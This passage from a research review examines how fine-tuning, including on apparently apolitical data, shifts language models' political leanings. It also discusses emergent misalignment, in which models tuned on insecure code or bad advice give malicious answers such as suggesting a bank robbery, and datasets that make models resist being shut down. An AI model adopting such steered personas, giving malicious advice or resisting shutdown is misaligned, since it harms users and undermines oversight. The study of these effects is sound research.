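GPT-3.5 moved much further than Llama-2-7B, so Chen and colleagues tested whether size was the reason. They added Llama-2-13B and the older GPT-2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, and trained all four models on three topics. GPT-3.5 ended furthest toward the intended side, followed by Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-2-XL. The team concluded that larger models are more vulnerable to steering.

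The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI never published GPT-3.5's size, so the team had to assume that it exceeded 13 billion parameters. The models also differ in age, and only the two Llama models share a training set. Of those two, the larger mostly shifted less, although it ended closer to the intended side. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller shifts to its stronger initial left lean, which gave it little room to move further in that direction.

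Having more room to move right can't explain the gap between GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, because GPT-3.5 also ended further right on every off-topic test in the table. A larger model may know better what a conservative would say, and so need fewer examples to pick up the pattern. Evidence from prompting supports this explanation. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas to adopt, and the larger models shifted further. But adopting a persona from a prompt is a different process from fine-tuning, and four ill-matched models aren't enough to establish whether size explains the gap.

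### Hand-picked answers, magazines and social media

The idea of tuning a chatbot to one political side is older than IDEOINST. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes RightWingGPT, which Rozado made from a Davinci model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. He wanted it to be socially conservative, in favour of free markets, hawkish on foreign policy, patriotic, and willing to give up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism.

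The core training data consisted of 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political tests and 224 longer answers, all curated by hand and partly inspired by writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Another OpenAI model then rephrased the questions to create more examples. Accounts of the dataset's size differ. In his first announcement, quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, Rozado gave the number of long answers as 489. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems* put the total at about 5,000 data points, presumably including the rephrased versions.

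The computing for trials, training and testing cost less than $300. RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers on questionnaires that Rozado had kept out of the training data. He compared it with ChatGPT rather than with the Davinci model he had started from, so the result does not show how much the training changed the model's answers.

In 2024 Rozado repeated the exercise on GPT-3.5 with far more text. LeftWingGPT was trained on 34,434 snippets and RightWingGPT on 31,848, taken from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *National Review*, from books, and from answers that GPT-3.5 generated for the purpose. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on 14,293 longer snippets meant to combine the two sides. Each model scored in or near its intended region on the political tests. These datasets were about 30 times the size of the ones that Chen and colleagues used, which suggests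 that Rozado used much more text than he needed.

The form of the data may matter more than the amount. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) studied two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They collected right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning posts from political forums on Reddit, then used the larger Llama3-70B to filter out posts that were off-topic or had the wrong political leaning. Training on plain posts moved a model's Political Compass position only weakly and erratically.

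They then turned the posts into two datasets. For the instruction data, Llama3-70B wrote a question for each post to answer, which gave 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. For the preference data, it wrote the answers too, one on the intended side and one opposed to it, which gave 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs for DPO. They trained with LoRA on a single graphics processor.

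Both the social media data and the preference pairs moved the models in the intended direction, as measured by the Political Compass Test and by GPT-4, which rated answers to a handful of questions about parties, politicians and the model's own ideology on a 20-point scale. Models trained on the preference pairs also wrote full arguments in much better prose than those trained on social media, which answered in clipped, lower-case fragments. For example, a left-tuned Mistral trained on social media described itself as a libertarian before trailing off with "can't afford it".

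Agiza and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the cleaner data and DPO. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the source of the answers, the training method and the number of examples all changed together. Supervised fine-tuning on Llama3-70B's answers would have isolated the effect of DPO. The source of the text probably explains most of the change in style, since models trained on social media posts tend to imitate their style.

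### Five positions instead of two

A left-right split is a coarse test, because a model can pass it by learning which of two sides to support. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to teach models five American positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right.

They began with 250,760 statements by 447 politicians, collected from the website OnTheIssues. To place each politician, they used a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), based on which members of Congress sponsor the same bills, and grouped the scores into five clusters. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person answers and added matching questions, leaving 2,093 to 6,843 question-answer pairs per position. They also trained the models to rank statements by how well they fitted an ideology, fill gaps in party manifestos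 and identify the subject of congressional bills.

Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were trained in two stages, first toward the broad left, right or centre and then toward the exact position. A standing instruction during training also told the models to hold firmly to their ideology, so the examples were not the only influence on them.

Fine-tuning clearly separated distant positions on the Political Compass Test. When the untuned models were only prompted to adopt a position, the progressive left scored 2.44 points to the left of the centre on the economic axis. Fine-tuning widened this gap to 7.38 points. Neighbouring positions stayed close together, with 1.03 points between the fine-tuned progressive-left and left-wing models and 1.88 points between the two right-wing models. Neither of these differences was statistically significant.

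The ranking test gave similar results. Paschalides and colleagues had the tuned models rank sets of five statements and measured the correlation between the rankings, with 1 for identical and −1 for reversed. In Mistral, the progressive-left and conservative-right models disagreed strongly, at −0.61, when the prompt also named their ideology. The progressive-left and left-wing models scored 0.70 without such a prompt, which means that they ranked the statements in much the same way, although the team counts that score as a robust distinction.

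Finally, the models decided whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and the researchers scored them on the same scale as real politicians. All the fine-tuned models fell in the correct order from left to right, as did the untuned models when a prompt told them which position to take. The fine-tuned version was closer than the prompted one to the average politician in each group in only 8 of 15 comparisons. The prompt also gave the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could do well by supporting its own side without considering what the bill would do.

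### A consistent outlook or borrowed phrases?

These results don't resolve the dispute over what the models learn. The models might acquire something like a general outlook that shapes their answers to unfamiliar questions. Or they might pick up stock phrases about personal responsibility or systemic inequality, which a judge recognises as partisan in any answer.

To check the second possibility, Chen and colleagues retested their models on the Political Compass questions with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Right-leaning training still moved GPT-3.5 to the right by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the topic, but moved Llama-2-7B by only 0.03 to 0.34. Leftward shifts ranged from 0.35 to 0.71 across both models. Phrase-copying that only GPT-4 could detect is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-3.5's rightward shift, but it could account for much of Llama's apparent shift to the right. However, Claude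 might recognise the same phrases.

Tests without a judge give stronger evidence, because a model that replies with a single letter can't use stock phrases. In such a test, the tuned Gemma 3 model that Graham and colleagues examined still chose more right-coded options than its balanced control did. But models they trained to the right also chose starboard over port 58% to 62% of the time, up from 47% before training, and most of their left-trained models chose it less often than before. Choices between east and west did not change. Starboard has no political meaning, so at least part of what spreads seems to be an association with the word "right".

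*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) gives the outlook account some support. Tam used text from Congress to look for a partisan direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. A single direction in one layer correctly ranked pairs of one Republican and one Democratic text about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the activity along that direction while the model was writing shifted its output systematically. If one direction affects many political answers, a small amount of training could plausibly move them all together. But Tam altered the model's activity directly instead of fine-tuning it, and a direction that separates congressional texts may partly track each party's vocabulary.

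The outlook account does worst on consistency across topics. Llama-2-7B moved left on guns after training on conservative answers about immigration. One sample answer in *PoliTune*, evidently from a left-tuned model, strongly agrees that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment. That is usually a right-wing priority, but the answer defends it with left-wing phrases about stagnant wages and a more equitable economy. The models with five positions also failed to separate neighbouring ideologies, although real politicians in neighbouring groups overlap too.

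Some of the movement may not be political learning. Kamal and colleagues found that non-political training data changed questionnaire scores about as often as political data did. Even chat models that nobody has steered are not fully consistent. They drift toward the position that a user's wording or self-description suggests, which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call "ideological mimicry". It would be unreasonable to expect a tuned model to be more coherent than it was before tuning.

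Fine-tuning probably teaches a model a general political leaning. The model learns more than a set of phrases, since its choices change as well as its wording, but far less than a worked-out ideology. A general leaning may be enough for someone who wants to slant a chatbot's answers.

### Newer models

The 2024 experiments used GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, which are now obsolete and far weaker than current assistants, so their exact shifts shouldn't be projected onto newer systems. Newer systems could shift more if larger models are easier to steer, but better safety training could make them shift less.

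In 2026, Graham and colleagues partly filled this gap by finding shifts in GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, which are more recent models, though no longer the strongest available. The shifts persisted when they mixed the slanted examples with generic data.

Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, applied the method outside the United States. They tuned the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to speak for Flemish parties in a simulation of the coalition talks that followed Belgium's 2019 elections. Gemma itself generated the training data in Dutch from each party's manifesto. Each example contained a citizen's question, an answer in the party's voice, and a rejected answer that either reflected an opposing ideology or took no clear position. The team trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO.

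Their reason for using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO bears directly on the dispute about phrases. They argue that supervised fine-tuning only makes the partisan text more likely, so the model adopts a partisan style but keeps its tendency towards neutrality and returns to it under hostile questioning. DPO also makes the neutral and opposing answers less likely, so it should change the model more deeply.

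The argument fits the mathematics of the two methods, but the experiment doesn't test it. Van Mulders and colleagues report no political scores from before training and no comparison between the two stages. During the talks, each agent also received relevant passages from its party's manifesto, which could have kept its positions in line with the party's even without fine-tuning.

The simulation shows that tuned models can maintain party positions through a long negotiation. Over three runs covering 22 policy areas, 57% of the provisions in the final agreements came from a party's manifesto, either intact or in weaker form. Another 22% had no basis in the manifestos or the parties' opening statements. The largest party, N-VA, had the most influence in every run, but the model that drafted the agreements was also tuned on N-VA's manifesto. In early trials, an untuned model drafted agreements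 that favoured the moderate parties. The team leaves a proper comparison with untuned and prompt-only agents to future work.

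## Training on data that look apolitical

Companies that fine-tune a chatbot usually have no political aim. They may want it to answer finance questions, or to advise managers on staff problems in a particular style, but such data can still steer the model. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 measured answers about economics, music, workplace policy or business, and its answers then shifted on subjects as distant as criminal justice and medicine.

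### The training data

The main dataset contains 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. For a question about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer is that taxes on capital and profits discourage investment. The left-leaning answer is that a progressive tax system has to include capital income and wealth, and the balanced one covers the trade-off between efficiency and fairness. The team also rewrote all three sets of answers in the friendlier tone of ChatGPT, without changing the content.

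Other datasets are closer to what a company might use. One has 62 questions about topics such as pricing, revenue forecasts and investment portfolios, with separate left- and right-leaning answers. Another has 50 workplace questions, with answers written as a human-resources consultant who looks for structural causes. When a manager asks why women leave the company at a higher rate than men, for example, the answer treats it as an urgent systemic problem and recommends a pay audit. A third has 100 questions about music with two sets of answers, one written as a conservative country fan and the other as a progressive who prefers hip-hop, pop and indie.

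The datasets pass moderation checks, and someone screening them for harmful content such as slurs or conspiracy theories would find nothing to remove, but some are more political than others. An economist would recognise the slant of the tax answers at once, and the workplace answers consistently take one position on diversity. The music answers are closer to apolitical, although the country fan also objects to filthy lyrics in children's songs.

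### Breadth

The first of the study's two measures is breadth, the range of absent topics on which a model shifts. On the study's scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), the shift on a topic is the mean score after fine-tuning minus the mean score before:

$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{after}} - \bar{s}_{\text{before}}$$

Graham and colleagues calculated $\Delta$ for ten topics, including criminal justice, the environment, health, history before 1900 and cultural taste. A topic counts towards breadth if its $\Delta$ differs significantly from zero. Their averages across topics were:

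| Training data | Examples | Mean $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 |
| Business, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 |
| Business, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace policy | 50 | +0.15 |

Both economics models moved significantly on all ten topics. The right-leaning one moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). The shift extended to everyday matters such as holidays and food, but answers about hobbies and games barely changed. In the forced-choice test, the right-leaning economics model picked the left-coded option 23% of the time and the left-leaning one 84%. Both models scored within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the shift.

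The workplace data shifted the model almost as much as the left-leaning economics data did, with a quarter as many examples. There was no neutral or opposing version of the workplace data, so part of the +0.15 shift could come from something other than their slant. Fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have moved the model left, though, since none of the balanced economics sets did so on average.

Music had about as much effect as economics. Averaged over the same ten topics, the country fan's answers moved the model right (−0.22) and the progressive listener's moved it left (+0.15). A second pair of music datasets, with 150 questions about taste, contained answers from a classical-music snob and from someone open to all kinds of music. The snob's answers moved the model right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08) and on non-Western politics (+0.10), for an average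 of only −0.03. This mix would fit a snobbish professor, who isn't necessarily right-wing on every topic. Graham and colleagues think their models adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing, but they don't yet know the mechanism.

### Why balanced data moved the model right

Training on the balanced economics answers also shifted GPT-4.1 to the right. The shift averaged about 0.05 and was significant on all ten topics. Graham and colleagues infer that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications compared with the model's default.

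The tone of the answers probably mattered more. When the balanced answers had the same content but ChatGPT's tone, the average shift fell to between −0.01 and −0.02. Academic prose may itself move the model away from its usual, left-leaning way of answering. The model's economic score also moved only to the midpoint, from 0.54 to 0.50.

The balanced model is the natural control for the other two. In the run that included all three, the right-leaning model ended about 0.15 to the right of the balanced one, and the left-leaning model about 0.25 to its left. The left-leaning answers therefore had the larger effect relative to the control, although the two slants look equally powerful when measured from the original GPT-4.1.

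### Extreme answers to open questions

An average shift of 0.19 could mean that every answer moved slightly or that a few moved a lot. To look for extreme answers, the team asked eight questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", covering ethnic groups, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership. They sampled 20 answers to each question and had GPT-4.1 label each answer as extreme or not.

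Neither the original model nor the balanced economics model gave any extreme answers. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave them 28% of the time overall. In one, it attributed racial disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences rather than to discrimination. It gave extreme answers 70% of the time to the question about Jewish people, but never to those about gay marriage and women in leadership. The country fan's model gave extreme answers 51% of the time overall.

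The 28% figure has a wide margin of error, from 7% to 48%, because it is based on only eight questions. It also depends on what the judge counts as extreme. The published examples of extreme output include an answer that low-skilled immigration lowers wages and costs the state money, which many mainstream conservatives believe. Others, about inherited differences between ethnic groups, are extreme by almost any standard. The researchers read every flagged answer and largely agreed with the judge.

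The left-leaning economics model gave extreme answers only 1% of the time, but these questions mostly invite right-wing extremism. A separate set of 85 prompts, many of them leading, covered left-wing extremes such as revolutionary violence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average extremity score on these prompts was 0.11 for the original model, 0.37 for the left-leaning model and 0.31 for the right-leaning model. Some of the left-leaning model's increase therefore seems to come from a greater willingness to go along with provocative requests from either side.

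### Amplification and the few-shot preview

The study's second measure, amplification, is the shift that fine-tuning produces beyond few-shot prompting with the same data:

$$\text{amplification} = \Delta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \Delta_{\text{few-shot}}$$

For the few-shot version, the researchers put five random question-and-answer pairs from the training set into the original model's system prompt. They told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, which gives prompting a fair chance to match fine-tuning. They repeated this with five different draws of pairs.

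Graham and colleagues propose using few-shot prompting to preview the effect of fine-tuning. Before paying for training, a developer could put a few training examples in a prompt, ask about unrelated topics, and see which way the answers shift. Their results support this method only for left-leaning data. The table gives the shifts from a separate run of the evaluation, so the averages differ slightly from those above.

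| Tested on | Right, fine-tuned | Right, few-shot | Left, fine-tuned | Left, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.23 | −0.22 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Health | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Average of ten absent topics | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

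On economics itself, five examples in the prompt shifted the model nearly as much as training on all 200. On other topics, left-leaning examples in the prompt produced about three quarters of the shift that training later produced. Right-leaning examples produced almost none of it, and on criminal justice they moved the model in the opposite direction. A developer who relied on prompting to preview the effects of training would have judged the right-leaning data safe.

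The team's explanation is that fine-tuning can override safety training but prompting can't. This is consistent with prompting's failure to reproduce the extreme answers. But the preview may also have a leftward bias. Five examples from the classical-music snob moved the model left on most topics, by as much as 0.19 on criminal justice. If prompts of this kind tend to push GPT-4.1 left whatever they contain, then some of the preview's success with left-leaning data is luck. A balanced prompt moved the economics score by only 0.01, and running the same control on the other ten topics would help test for this bias.

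The team also tried the preview on two datasets from other researchers. One trains GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious, which also changes its answers about matters such as autonomy and being shut down. Averaged over 20 such attitudes, the rate was 31.5% after fine-tuning and 27.4% with few-shot prompting, although the two rates differed a good deal on individual items. The other dataset consists of insecure computer code. Fine-tuning on it can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, a result known as emergent misalignment. Few-shot prompting didn't reproduce that. Graham and colleagues say this is expected because prompting leaves safety training intact, but it also means that the preview would not have warned anyone of the problem before training.

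### Where the effect is weaker

The shifts were much smaller in Gemma 3. Left-leaning economics moved the judge's scores by only +0.09, and the right-leaning slant showed a clear effect only in the forced choices. The training method may explain some of the difference from GPT-4.1. The team trained Gemma with LoRA, and Gemma's shifts grew with larger added matrices and more passes through the data.

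The results on OpinionQA were modest too. Training on right-leaning economics reduced GPT-4.1's slight Democratic lean from 0.05 to 0.01, and training on left-leaning economics raised it to 0.07. The right-leaning model became more similar to Republicans without becoming less similar to Democrats. The gap between the two economics models varied widely by topic. On the 2020 questions, it was 0.24 for guns but only 0.01 for race. The right-leaning model had volunteered extreme remarks about ethnic groups, yet it answered the survey's questions on race much as the left-leaning model did, so its free answers and its survey answers can't both measure the same underlying attitude.

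An ordinary assistant tone seems to moderate the model's open answers more than its forced choices. When the right-leaning economics answers were written in a tone like ChatGPT's, the rate of extreme answers to open questions fell from 28% to 2%, and the average shift shrank from about −0.20 to −0.13. This is reassuring, since most companies would train an assistant in that tone. But the forced choices hardly changed, with 27% left-coded picks instead of 23%, and on OpinionQA the assistant version shifted slightly further right than the academic one.

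Adding 200 examples about programming, productivity and practical tasks to the 200 economics answers cut the left-leaning model's shift by about half (+0.10 instead of +0.20) and left the right-leaning model with almost none (−0.02). The left-leaning model still differed significantly from the original on all ten topics, while the right-leaning model did so only on the environment and on science and technology.

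The researchers suggest that right-leaning data lose more of their effect because they work against GPT-4.1's left-leaning default. The tone of the general examples may also have weakened the right-leaning shift, which was more sensitive to tone. Those examples presumably moved the model back toward an assistant's usual style. The openly political answers that Chen and colleagues used kept their effect under far heavier dilution. Dilution may therefore work against a few hundred mild answers that lean one way but fail against other slanted data. This study tested only one dilution ratio.

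For all the GPT-4.1 figures, the team trained only one model on each dataset, so the margins of error cover the choice of questions but not the randomness of training. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that some small datasets lose their side effects when the same model is trained on them again. Such randomness probably doesn't explain the economics result, because the academic, assistant and business versions all moved in the expected directions, but the workplace result depends on one run.

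### Style without political content

The economics experiment shows that tone affects the size of a shift, and tone alone may be enough to cause one. As a test outside politics, Graham and colleagues wrote 100 answers about food safety in two versions, one plainly scientific and one with accurate facts in the voice of a wellness magazine. The judge scored the resulting models from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). The wellness version moved GPT-4.1 by almost half the scale on health questions, while the scientific version moved it slightly the other way. The wellness model's score for pushing back when users described dangerous delusions also fell, from 0.74 to 0.58.

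A researcher on a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk ran a political version of this test. The researcher took 848 passages from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's social media posts, keeping evolution as the subject. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to classify the rewritten passages by political bias, it labelled almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

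GPT-4.1 scored significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test after training on the rewritten passages. Training on an even mix of rewritten and original passages had a smaller effect in the same direction. The most likely explanation is that the model associates this way of writing with a particular kind of speaker and adopts some of that speaker's views.

The choice of test weakens the evidence. Kamal and colleagues found that training on non-political data often shifts scores on this test, so a shift alone proves little. The experiment partly addresses this objection, because the researcher also trained a model on Wallace's original text and because the effect grew with the share of Trump-style passages. Each model took the test ten times, which measures random variation but not the sensitivity to wording that Röttger and colleagues found. The experiment also covers only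 one style, which is very recognisable. Testing a second style with the opposite political associations would show whether the direction of the shift depends on the speaker's politics.

### Sports teams

The sports-team experiment used a much weaker political signal. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each training example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, answered with a team's name. One version was trained on 98 examples naming teams from coastal states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

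The models then rated, from 0 to 9, their agreement with nine political items, such as gay marriage, abortion and the Republican Party. Terry had registered the questions in advance. Each answer was a single digit, and Terry read the probabilities of the five most likely tokens instead of sampling answers.

Both models changed a great deal, but in similar ways. The original model had put at least 95% of its probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions, while the tuned models spread theirs over several digits. Both supported gun rights, a conservative position, more than the original did, but they also supported abortion. Both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original gave 5. Neither leaned clearly liberal or conservative overall, so the prediction failed.

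Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to voice opinions, since the original model usually denies having opinions and the training data consist entirely of them. Alternatively, training may have damaged the models. When Terry asked them to explain their more radical ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves, said they had meant a different number, or wrote nonsense. The coastal model was the less coherent of the two.

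Another possible explanation is the format of the data. The examples in each set all have the same question but different answers. A model minimises its loss on such data by spreading probability over about a hundred teams, so the training may have taught the models to spread probability more evenly over short answers in general. That would flatten the ratings similarly in both models, regardless of which teams they were trained on. A control trained on favourite colours or foods in the same format would show how much of the change depends on sport or region.

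Regional preferences could still have a small political effect, since nine questions and two training runs could easily miss one. But the experiment does show that plausible associations are a poor guide to what the model will do. A model's political answers can also change a lot without its political lean changing.

### When the direction can be predicted

The direction of the model's political shift was predictable when the training answers took a position or clearly belonged to a type of speaker whose politics are well known, as in the economics, workplace and country-music data. The classical-music snob's politics are harder to guess, and the model's shifts on that data were mixed. A list of team names reveals very little about the speaker beyond a region.

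The direction also depends on what the model has already learned, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on invented documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preference for cream cheese over Brie to a belief that good things should be affordable, while the other's attributed it to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese preferences alone. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

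The cheese data were consistent with both values, and the earlier documents determined which one the model learned. In most models, the association comes from pretraining without anyone intending it, and the developer has to guess what it is. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* reports that reward models trained on data about truth acquired a left lean, usually a stronger one in larger models, which few would have guessed.

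People are not good at guessing how a dataset will change a model. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to produce 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets, each of which gives a model an unexpected behaviour, such as acting distressed or answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to choose each one's side effect from a list of eight. The researchers chose an effect that the dataset really had in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86%, partly because it often chose resistance to being shut down, which two thirds of the datasets caused. It identified the effect that each dataset was built to produce 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% expected by chance. The search had favoured datasets whose effects are hard for a reader to guess, so ordinary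 data should be easier to judge.

Looking inside the model helps somewhat in predicting the effects of training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on dozens of others. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). The best methods based on the model's internal activity reached 0.45. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) made forecasts from the training data before any tuning. For Qwen2.5-32B and a hidden preference for pandas, its forecast had the right direction but was far too low, at 23% compared with 63% after tuning. Checks for keywords and related meanings had found nothing.

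The size of a shift may be easier to predict than its direction. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often they did the same on others. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another subject. Across models and training settings, the two rates fell close to a line:

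$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each pair of subjects. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.8. If half the answers on the training subject are unsafe, about 31% of the answers on the other subject should be unsafe. If training raises the first rate to 84%, the second should rise to about 62%.

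A developer who has fitted the line on a few models can estimate the spread in a new one from its behaviour on the training subject. For a model left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation in flattery but only 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test political lean, and a developer must know which behaviour to look for to fit the line.

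No method has yet reliably predicted a political shift from apolitical data. The few-shot preview is the only one that its inventors tested on political lean, and it missed most of the shift to the right. Training on 200 examples takes little compute, so a developer can instead fine-tune a trial copy and a balanced control, then test both on topics far from the training data.

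## Why the shift spreads from topic to topic

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on right-leaning answers about taxes, and the model then gives harsher answers about prison sentences. The training data never mentioned prisons, so something in the model must connect the two subjects. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The persona explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would write the tax answers and then answers everything as that person. The shared-components explanation is that the model's opinions on taxes and prisons depend on some of the same internal parts, so training that changes one opinion also changes the other. The lost-caution explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the restraint the developer trained into the model, so the model expresses stronger opinions of every kind. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they make different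 predictions.

### Inferring who wrote the examples

Much of the evidence for the persona explanation comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

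*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced this result and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers. Training on any of the incorrect sets made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct sets did not. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

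To find what had changed inside the model, the team then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations (the numbers its internal units produce as it processes text) into many features that people can often interpret. Ten features had strong control over the misbehaviour. The strongest responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the tuned models.

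Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character, because this makes the code more probable and so lowers the training loss, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects. The same reasoning applies to politics. If a model becomes more likely to write as a conservative economist, it predicts right-leaning tax answers better, but it also becomes more likely to express the views that economist would probably hold on prisons.

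This doesn't yet explain why the model fails to learn the narrow lesson. The loss covers only the training examples, so a model that turns conservative only on taxes can score as well as one that turns conservative on everything. Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad change is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares broad and narrow misalignment on efficiency and stability, and reports that the broad version was much easier to reach. One intuitive reason is that a narrow change has to alter some answers while leaving all the others alone, and the training data never reward leaving the others alone.

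Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also searched for narrower solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice while varying how the size of the updates changed during training. They hoped to find a model that fitted the data equally well but behaved better on other subjects, but they found no meaningful difference. This is only mild support for Soligo and colleagues, because a narrow solution might exist that changing the size of the updates can't reach.

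Graham and colleagues found some signs of personas in their political models. Their right-leaning economics model engaged with claims about race and intelligence when a user presented them academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. A model trained on pseudoscientific answers about food safety agreed with challenges to mainstream opinion, whether they came from the left or the right. Both models behaved more like particular kinds of people than like points on a left-right scale. The team noticed these patterns by reading outputs, but did not count how often they occurred.

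### Evidence against a single persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is ordinary generalisation to similar prompts. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the untuned model's activations to measure each prompt's distance from the training data. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because the team averaged answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from each model's best-performing layer.

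They then compared fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted to be evil. If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, the two should behave alike. Across four models trained on insecure code, the average correlation with distance was −0.75, compared with −0.08 for the prompted versions. But the prompted correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the near-zero average doesn't mean that the prompted models' behavior was unrelated to distance.

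The form of the data also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. The team did not find a single internal pattern behind all the misbehaviour. Removing the pattern associated with bad medical advice lowered the misalignment rate of a model trained on such advice from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the same pattern from a model trained on insecure code raised its rate to 15.3%.

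This is good evidence against a single evil persona that appears in every context, but weaker evidence against personas in general. Training could make a persona appear more readily in some contexts than in others, and different datasets could evoke different personas. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features.

Distance from the training data doesn't obviously explain the political results either. In one of the runs that Graham and colleagues reported, training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics answers shifted it more on criminal justice than on new economics questions. The model's activations for criminal justice questions might still be close to those for the training data, but Li, Dai and colleagues did not test political data.

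Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to accidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in length between the good and bad answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Political datasets that answer the same questions from both sides in the same style are less exposed to this problem.

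### Political neurons

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that different political topics might share. Neurons are units in a model's feed-forward layers that each produce one activation per token. The team fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on IDEOINST, the dataset that Chen and colleagues built, to make a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model for each of the six topics.

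To find the neurons that distinguish left from right on topic $t$, they gave both versions the same questions and answers and compared the activations of each neuron $i$ over the $N$ tokens of the answers:

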